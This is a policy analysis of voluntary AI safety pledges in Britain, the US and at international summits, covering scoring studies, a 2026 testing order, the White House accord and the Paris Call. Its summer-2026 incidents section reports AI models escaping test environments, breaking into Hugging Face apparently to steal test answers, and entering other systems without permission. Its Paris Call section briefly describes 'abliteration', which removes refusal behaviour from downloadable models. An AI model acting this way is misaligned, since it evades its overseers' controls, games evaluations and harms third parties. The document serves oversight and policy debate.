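*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails that Burnham proposed. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham suggested to MPs that these experts might work inside the labs. Finally, AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants other countries to agree to the guardrails in a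 "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. In the meantime, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with this, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that his principles had come out of conversations with the labs. He did not address the redactions, though they show that independent verification can be of little use when the developer controls publication.

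On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law requiring this, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that a country that legislated alone could lose access to the technology.

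### Whether compulsion would cost Britain its access

Reynolds's argument also concerns the many British organisations that rent AI from foreign companies. They may need the newest models to defend themselves against attackers who already have them. Burnham told MPs that more AI-assisted cyberattacks were reported to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. If a testing law delayed a model's British launch by three months, hospitals and banks would spend those months with weaker tools than criminals abroad. Such a delay is more likely than a complete withdrawal, because a company with customers in Britain would lose them by leaving.

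The September reports weaken the argument, at least as it applies to testing. Voluntary testing was supposed to secure early access, but two of the most important developers were apparently withholding models anyway. According to Wired, both had also asked Parliament to regulate, so they would find it awkward to leave over a moderate law. They might leave over a severe one, particularly if it added a British test to an American one with different requirements. The risk therefore depends a good deal on the details of a bill that the government has never published.

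Ministers also use the institute's expertise to persuade companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, and that safety groups around the world use its tools. Cooperating is in developers' own interest because the staff find flaws at public expense. If the institute could block a release, however, a company's lawyers might start to vet every message its engineers sent there. To reduce this risk, the government could give the legal powers to a separate regulator and keep the institute as its technical adviser. Companies would still know that the regulator might see the findings, so they would probably be somewhat less candid. But without the institute's knowledge, the regulator could hardly judge a company's claims.

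The institute's limited budget restricts how much it can test, whether companies submit their models voluntarily or are compelled to. Metreweli compared the institute's £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion. The latest budget added £500 million, but that is shared between testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. If the law required every developer to submit every advanced model, the institute would have to test far more models or choose which to leave out.

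The government's other reason is speed. Narayan told the human rights committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit a technology that changes so fast. The institute can design a new test within weeks of noticing a new danger, while an act of Parliament takes many months. But an act could oblige developers to provide access and leave the institute to decide what to look for, and that obligation would not go out of date when the models changed. The government also has not introduced the bill it promised more than two years ago, so it can't easily blame Parliament for the delay.

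### What a compulsory test would decide

Critics of voluntary testing must also decide what should happen when a model does badly, which is a harder problem. Aircraft and medicines, Metreweli's examples, have to meet standards that regulators have refined over decades. No agreed standard exists for how much help with a cyberattack is too much, and the Business Committee put the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first among its ten gaps. If the institute's directors are right that nobody can prove current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, a law that demanded proof would block the release of all such systems. Politicians could demand less than proof, but they would then have to decide how much danger the public should accept. The committee thinks they should, because otherwise each company will decide for itself.

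The law would also miss some models. Chinese developers increasingly release models that anyone can download, as the committee acknowledged, and a developer with no business in Britain has little reason to obey a British regulator. Metreweli wants independent evaluation to cover such models too. Britain could examine them once they were public, but by then copies would have spread widely. This is a good reason to seek an international agreement as well, but not to exempt OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have offices and customers in Britain.

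Parliament could impose some duties without setting a pass mark. It could require developers to tell the institute about a new model, give it time to test the model, and publish whether the institute had tested it. A company could still release a model against the institute's advice, but not in secret. Compulsory incident reporting would be simpler, and ministers already accept the principle in cyber security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government has promised to pass, would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. An AI developer whose model escaped its test environment would have no equivalent duty to tell the institute.

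## The White House pledges of 2023 and the accord of 2026

Most of the companies that Britain and Canada have been asking to cooperate voluntarily are American. The US government can legislate for them directly, and they can hardly threaten to leave. Yet Joe Biden in 2023 and Donald Trump in 2026, presidents from opposing parties, both settled for voluntary commitments. Five companies signed both sets. Researchers have since scored the 2023 commitments and found faults in how the White House wrote them. Their findings offer a way to judge the 2026 commitments.

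### The May meeting and the eight commitments

On 4 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and President Biden joined briefly. Harris told the executives they had a legal as well as a moral responsibility for the safety of their products, and she raised the possibility of new regulation. Her case rested largely on what the technology might do, because she had no incident like Tumbler Ridge to show them.

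In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments. Eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on each commitment.

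| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack their own models, with outside help, to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about risks and about attempts to get past safeguards | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Protect unreleased models from theft | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find faults | 34% |
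| Watermarking | Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate the public | 35% |

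The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released, so it might not have covered any models from a company well behind OpenAI. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Congress has not passed a general law imposing such obligations. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

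### How the researchers scored them

The White House had not defined what a company must do to keep each promise. Wang and colleagues therefore broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text, and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

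Take the commitment on model weights. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Wang and colleagues drew three indicators from this commitment:

- The company keeps the weights in a suitably secure environment. General good practice in cloud security didn't count.
- The company has a programme to detect insider threats to its models.
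- Only staff who need the weights for their jobs can get at them. Restrictions on data or code didn't count.

Anthropic earned the point for a secure environment because it had described protections designed for weights, including controls that need two people to operate. It earned the point for insider threats because its safety framework (a company's published rules for testing its models and responding when they reach a danger threshold) mentioned an insider-threat programme. It did not earn the point for staff access, because the framework described tools for managing access but did not specify that they covered the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored two out of three, or 67 percent, while Amazon and Google each scored one.

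Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The figures differ because they list Palantir, a data-analysis company, among the companies with no points but give it all three points in their detailed scores. This commitment has the lowest average of the eight with or without Palantir's points.

### What a zero means

A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough evidence in the company's own publications. They did not use press reports or leaks. Anthropic may well have limited access to its weights in 2024, since a company that puts two-person controls on its weights is unlikely to let just any employee copy them. It lost the point because it had not published this clearly enough. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, because the details could help thieves, and only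 the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything.

Half the companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report faults. These zeros are stronger evidence of inaction than zeros for work that a company might have reason to keep secret. Such a reward works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that offered one would normally have advertised it.

Some companies also got points they had not earned. Eight made no sound or image models, so the researchers gave them full marks for watermarking by default. Inflection, a chatbot developer, scored 11 points, or 37 percent, and four of those points were for watermarking. Without that commitment, it would have scored 7 out of 26, or 27 percent. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

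The scoring involved considerable judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 percent of the combinations, but assigning points at random in the same proportions would have produced agreement on about half. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. The broad pattern is more reliable, partly because Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review found something similar when she asked the first seven signatories about their commitments in 2024. Six replied, and according to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting.

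### Whether the pledges changed anything

Even a perfect score could not show that the pledge had changed a company's conduct, because Wang and colleagues scored each company once, after it had signed, and did not score any company that hadn't signed. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before it released the model in March 2023, two months before Harris's meeting, so its points for red-teaming may have had nothing to do with the White House. The July signatories averaged 69 percent and the September signatories 45 percent, but the researchers suspect that the July companies already worked in ways that fit the commitments.

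The pledge to share information with the government is the one most likely to have changed what companies did. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. The institute did not exist in July 2023, so neither company could have been giving it access before signing the pledge. But both might have made the agreements without a pledge, since they had an interest in good relations with a new government tester.

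Wang and colleagues criticised the design of the commitments as well as the companies' conduct. The wording was often vague. A promise to protect children, for instance, could mean removing abusive images or keeping young children off a chatbot. The White House also gave much the same text to companies that do very different work, so firms that barely develop models promised to guard model weights. Apart from the promise of public reporting, the commitments gave the public no way to check whether a company had kept them. The researchers wanted signatories to report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, what they had done about each promise.

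### The testing order of June 2026

Three years later, the government's main concern was narrower: models that can find and exploit flaws in software. Trump postponed an order on the subject in May 2026 and signed it on 2 June. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave agencies 60 days to design a process that works like this:

1. A developer asks the government to assess a model. Officials measure its skill at cyberattacks with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
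2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The process is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Because the period is "up to 30 days", a company could comply by giving the government a single day. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the process. Still, officials who run their own benchmark don't have to rely on a company's claims about what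 its model can do.

Officials discussed the details with companies in private in August and did not publish the resulting framework. On 9 September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release it (ARI, 2026). The groups ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to the Center for American Progress, on the left. They accepted that parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage and could lead to regulatory capture.

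The letter also warned that the process contains a power to deny the public access to a model. That claim goes further than the order, which gives nobody a veto. But a company that hopes for federal contracts might find it hard to refuse an official who asked for another month, and while the framework is secret, outsiders would probably never learn of the request.

### The ban on foreign users

The same government was also willing to give orders. In June, the month of the G7 meeting in Évian, it issued a directive that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Restrictions of this kind alarmed British MPs in July. The directive did not require Anthropic's agreement, whereas a developer can decline to take part in the testing process.

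The ban seems to have been brief or to have had exceptions. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that it was testing one of those models, Claude Mythos 5, in July. In November Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public.

Orders work faster than persuasion, but this one addressed who could use the models, not how the models behaved. American companies could still lose control of a model during their own tests, and several did that summer.

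### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, it emerged that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that they were trying to steal the answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and had already reported it to law enforcement when OpenAI connected it to its own testing days later. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model had got past an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

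*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes incidents at two companies besides OpenAI. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident.

These incidents gave the government stronger evidence than Harris had in 2023. The companies had disclosed them, so no executive could dismiss them as speculation, and in the Hugging Face case the victim had detected the attack independently. Unlike the Canadian and Grok cases, they occurred because the companies' own tests went wrong, not because a customer misused a product.

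The Hugging Face incident alarmed people inside the labs too, and Fortune reported that they wanted the government to step in. Because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals, they wanted government-backed guidance that would apply to every company at once, with a way to verify that the others were slowing down. By late September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were both calling for slower development, according to a headline carried by Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In this case, unlike the others, some of the industry was asking the government to do more.

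### The accord of 29 September

Trump hosted the companies at the White House on 29 September. Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

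1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls and the monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
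3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but committed to them in any case. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

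Suppose another model tries to escape from a test. The internal controls should stop it, or at least raise an alarm. The internal team, and then the auditor, should already have checked that the alarm works. If the model escapes anyway, the board committee should hear about it and make sure someone repairs the fault. An auditor who had tried to break OpenAI's isolation mechanism before the Hugging Face attack might well have found the weakness.

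But the four layers include no duty to tell the victim, the government or the public, so Hugging Face would still have had to find the intruder by itself. The layers also do not slow anyone down or give a company any way to verify that its rivals are being careful. People in the labs had asked for more on both points.

Five of the accord's six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed the commitments in July 2023 but did not sign the accord. Musk's signature was perhaps the most useful of the six, because xAI had joined neither the 2023 commitments nor the New Delhi pledge.

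### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
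| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt internal minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The December list names SpaceX where reports of the signing had named xAI. Musk runs both.

Dates make a promise much easier to check. In the first week of January, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But as Stan points out, the companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on New Year's Eve and wait two years for the first report without breaking its promise. The standards are also internal, so six companies could each adopt a different minimum.

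On the four-step scale, the accord was a pledge in early December. Deutscher noted that the companies had implemented several of the measures before they signed, and that leading labs already had guardrails of the kind the accord describes. To measure the accord's effect later, an observer would need a record of what each company was doing in September 2026. If a company that had never used an auditor began using one, that would be fairly good evidence that the accord had mattered.

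### Whether the accord repairs the faults of 2023

The accord's wording is better than that of the 2023 pledges in places. Wang and colleagues could turn "hire an external auditor" into a yes-or-no indicator with little argument, but they had to decide for themselves what it meant to "empower" a safety team. The technical promises are as loose as before. Deutscher quotes the phrase "robust internal controls" from the accord, but neither the accord nor the December list defines how robust the controls must be, or how dangerous a model must become before a company holds it back. An auditor can confirm that a company meets its own standard, but that confirmation is worth little if the standard is low.

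The six signatories have more in common than the 16 companies of 2023, but the accord still fits some of them better than others. Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which other companies train their models. The accord's listed risks are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems, but xAI's best-known failure is Grok's sexualised images. An auditor could truthfully report that all of xAI's controls on the listed risks were working while Grok continued to produce sexualised images of people.

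The accord does least about public verification. It provides for an outside check, which the 2023 commitments had only for red-teaming, and an auditor's finding could in principle count as a verified result. But the company hires the auditor, and the findings go to its own board. Companies also hire their financial auditors, but American law requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion, the auditors work to common standards, and a public body inspects the large audit firms. AI auditing has no such system yet, though Deutscher mentions one early standard, released in 2025 by the start-up AIUC with advice from several AI companies.

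Some secrecy can be justified. A full account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the escape, and engineers may be more candid with an auditor who won't publish what they say. But a company could publish the auditor's name, what the auditor examined and how many serious faults remained without helping an attacker. The redactions that Liam Byrne raised with the British prime minister show how much a company may hold back. If the six companies followed the advice of Wang and colleagues, each would report publicly on all four layers by the end of March 2027.

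### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have drafted rules that would go well beyond the accord. By 4 December they had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a state such as California could keep stricter rules of its own. They differ in other respects:

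- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

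The SAFE AI Act would deal most directly with what happened in the summer. A liability rule would give a third-party victim such as Hugging Face a claim against the developer. Evaluators working inside a company might notice an escape before the victim did. Of the measures in the three proposals, a limit on the growth of capabilities also comes closest to the verified slowdown that people in the labs wanted. An approval required only at release, as in the MONITOR Act, would come too late to prevent an accident during earlier tests.

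People drafting rules for evaluations would also benefit from seeing the testing framework that the administration agreed to in private. ARI and its co-signatories gave this as one reason for asking Trump to publish it.

The accord is the signatories' joint position on legislation, and it names no bill or date. The signatories say that codifying the measures may eventually make sense, but this is only a statement. The measures are also much weaker than those in the three proposals, because nothing in the accord lets the government block a model.

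The prospect of binding federal rules puts little pressure on the companies for now. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day the companies signed the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, and unless he changes his mind, supporters of a bill would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

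## Summit pledges from Seoul to the Paris Call

Norway, Bahrain and Sierra Leone can't legislate for most of the leading AI developers, as the United States can, and few chief executives would meet their ministers individually. Denmark's ambassador, working alone, spent nine months getting a meeting and left it with a T-shirt and a cap. At a summit, small countries can make a request alongside larger ones, and each company gives all of them the same answer. But a text that many governments and companies must all accept tends to lose its details. The two main safety pledges of this kind date from Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in November 2026.

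### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and on its first day 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Later signatories brought the total to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

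Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, the company would explain how it measures severe risks, set the thresholds at which they would be "deemed intolerable", and describe how it would stay below them. Each company also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards couldn't keep a risk below the threshold.

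Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company adds filters, but testers get past them and nobody finds a fix. Under the pledge, the company would have to stop developing the model and not release it to the public.

However, each company sets its own thresholds. The companies agreed to take advice on them from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". No signatory is based in Norway, so the Norwegian government was not promised a say in how much risk its citizens would bear.

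Even supporters of the Seoul pledge expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, welcomed it but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought it would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The British science department sounded less eager. When Computer Weekly asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

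### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, found that six of the 16 companies kept the whole promise on time. In grades published on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, it gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. It found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a more generous picture because METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists every published framework without judging its quality. Ten of the 12 frameworks listed came from the original 16 companies, including one from Meta and a draft from xAI, both of which The Midas Project had faulted. Of the remaining original companies, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had a framework covering AI that runs on devices, and Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and the Technology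 Innovation Institute had published nothing. Two later signatories, 01.AI and Minimax, had also published nothing. A later version of METR's list still showed no framework from these six companies, which include all three Chinese signatories.

A published framework may also omit the promised conditions for halting development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such conditions in eight of the 12 frameworks, but not in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were therefore the only companies of the original 16 that had put in writing when they would stop developing a model.

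By July 2026, four of those six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Future of Life Institute reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The companies' own rules allowed this, since all 12 frameworks include a policy for updates. The institute grades strictly, but anyone can check this finding by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

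It is unclear how much of this record the Seoul pledge explains. OpenAI adopted its framework in 2023, before the summit, so the pledge can't have caused it. The pledge may have mattered more at Naver, whose home government co-hosted the summit.

### The complaint against Google

In March 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report on its safety tests. Fortune (2025) noted in April that Google had promised in Seoul to disclose what its models can and can't do and to be open about its risk assessments and their results. Google had made similar promises to the White House and under a G7 code of conduct. Google DeepMind answered that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", but did not say what the tests had found.

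PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* gives the campaigners' account of what came next. Google published its first safety report, which did not mention outside testing, almost a month after the model became available. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. Its further reports up to June still did not name them or state whether any government had taken part.

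On 29 August, in an open letter published by PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signatories included the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron and a former defence secretary, Des Browne. According to TIME, they wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to clarify its commitment. In PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 parliamentary signatures, Browne adds that treating such commitments as optional risks a race to deploy ever more powerful AI without proper safeguards.

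The charge that Google was late is fairly weak. The companies promised to disclose this information, but apparently did not promise to do so by the day of release, and PauseAI itself claims only that Google broke the "spirit" of the commitment.

PauseAI's other charge is stronger. The group says Google explicitly broke a commitment on outside involvement by not stating whether governments help to test its models, even after reporters asked. Google could have answered yes or no without helping an attacker. Britain's AI Security Institute also knew whether it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so British ministers could have given the parliamentarians the answer they were seeking from Google, although the government rarely discloses such things.

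Google made its only known correction four months before the letter, so the press probably deserves more credit for it than the parliamentarians. The complaint may have had a small effect, since MPs knew by January 2026 that the institute had tested Gemini 3 before release.

### From one Paris meeting to another

The Seoul frameworks were due for the Paris summit in February 2025, where the American and British governments refused to sign the closing statement. US Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that AI needed rules in order to advance.

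AI executives met government leaders in France again on 17 June 2026, at the G7 summit in Évian. The European governments wanted checks on American dominance (ABC News, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). The executives could offer only part of a solution, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models that same month, and no company can promise its foreign customers that this won't happen again. The G7 is also a poor forum for small states, which are not members.

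On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign the call, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, Macron hosted a meeting with a text that both governments and companies could sign.

### The Paris Call clause by clause

About 50 people joined that meeting on 9 November, at the Élysée Palace or by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). This was more access to company leaders in one day than Denmark's first ambassador got in two years.

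The complete text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its verbs show how firmly the signatories committed themselves on each subject.

| Subject | Who promises | Verb | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Everyone | "are committed to establishing" | Builds on existing frameworks |
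| Publication of test findings, and a shared public repository | Everyone | "agree to publish" | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Compliance with safety standards | Everyone | "commit to ensure" | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | No proposed rule |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | No set format |
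| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Developers | "commit to [...] support" | "where appropriate", "proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate" |
| Mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | Only operations "within their control" |
| Removal of safeguards from models | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | No promised action |
| Internal governance | Developers | "recognize the importance", "are committed to working on" | No required structure |
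| Incident reports | Everyone | "recognize the value" | Further cooperation is only to be explored |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | Concerns about systemic risks, on "reasonable grounds" |

None of these promises includes a deadline or a number. The signatories mention oversight by national authorities and evaluation by third parties, but they don't name anyone to check whether they keep the promises.

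The main new promise is to build shutdown mechanisms. It covers training and internal use as well as public release, so it would apply to an accident like July's attack on Hugging Face. But the developers promised only to have the mechanism and did not agree when to use it. In July, it would have done little good until somebody noticed the escape. The Seoul thresholds could have determined when to use it if several of the largest companies had not since weakened their promises to pause.

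The phrase "within their control" also exempts models that anyone can download, since a developer can't switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. Developers merely "acknowledge" the problem that such models raise. The declaration mentions "abliteration", in which someone with a copy of the model finds the internal pattern that appears when it refuses a request, then edits the weights so that the pattern can no longer form. The model then answers questions it was trained to refuse. Developers could have agreed to test how easily this works before releasing a model, but they promised nothing so specific.

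Developers qualified their promise to support outside evaluation more heavily than any other. The evaluation must be appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now gives an outside tester three days with a model could keep this promise without offering more time, and a company that gives no access could argue that testing was not appropriate.

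"Strict compliance" with safety standards sounds much firmer, but its effect depends on each country's law, because companies have little to comply with where there are few standards. France, Finland and the Netherlands have the EU's AI Act, but Canada's Bill C-34 has not passed, and Britain's business secretary has rejected a law requiring tests before release.

The wording is weakest on incident reports, although governments had their best evidence on this subject. The signatories see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Hugging Face itself signed the text, which would not oblige developers to warn future victims.

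Governments also made promises, including one to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. That promise is among the easiest to check, because a journalist in each country can ask for the channel's address. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation is harder, because Norway's government can take a report from an engineer in San Francisco but can't stop an American employer from dismissing that engineer. The governments also recognised that laws should clarify who is liable when harm crosses borders, both to protect victims and to give companies "legal certainty".

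States without a leading AI developer have the most to gain from the shared repository. Sierra Leone, for example, is unlikely to build a testing institute like Britain's. If the repository contained test results in a standard format, its officials could check a model's results before letting a ministry use it. But the signatories said only that the repository "could" include such results, and they did not define "non-sensitive". Sierra Leone would also be relying on tests designed by other people, who would probably not make safety in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language, one of the first things they measured.

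### Who signed and who did not

The published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes four civil society organisations, among them Bengio's LawZero, and the Japanese company Sakana AI, which the Dutch list omits.

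The text also differs slightly between versions. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version, which may be an earlier draft, omits "verification".

Comparing the Dutch list with earlier pledges shows how the companies have divided:

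| Company | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, list of 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Yes | No |
| Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Zhipu | Yes | No | No |
| Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Synthesia | No | No | Yes |

Only five of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul are on the Paris list. The Chinese companies are missing, as are some of the largest American ones. Four of the nine companies on the Paris list had made neither earlier pledge, including specialists such as Synthesia, which makes AI video. The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to how much of the frontier it covers.

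The American and Chinese governments did not sign either, though the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed anyway, so Google and Meta probably did not stay away simply because their government did. Both companies had joined the New Delhi commitments in February, so they do not avoid pledges to foreign governments in general. The Paris text goes further than New Delhi's, with language on national oversight and cross-border harm that a company's lawyers might dislike. The declaration remains open, and either company could still sign.

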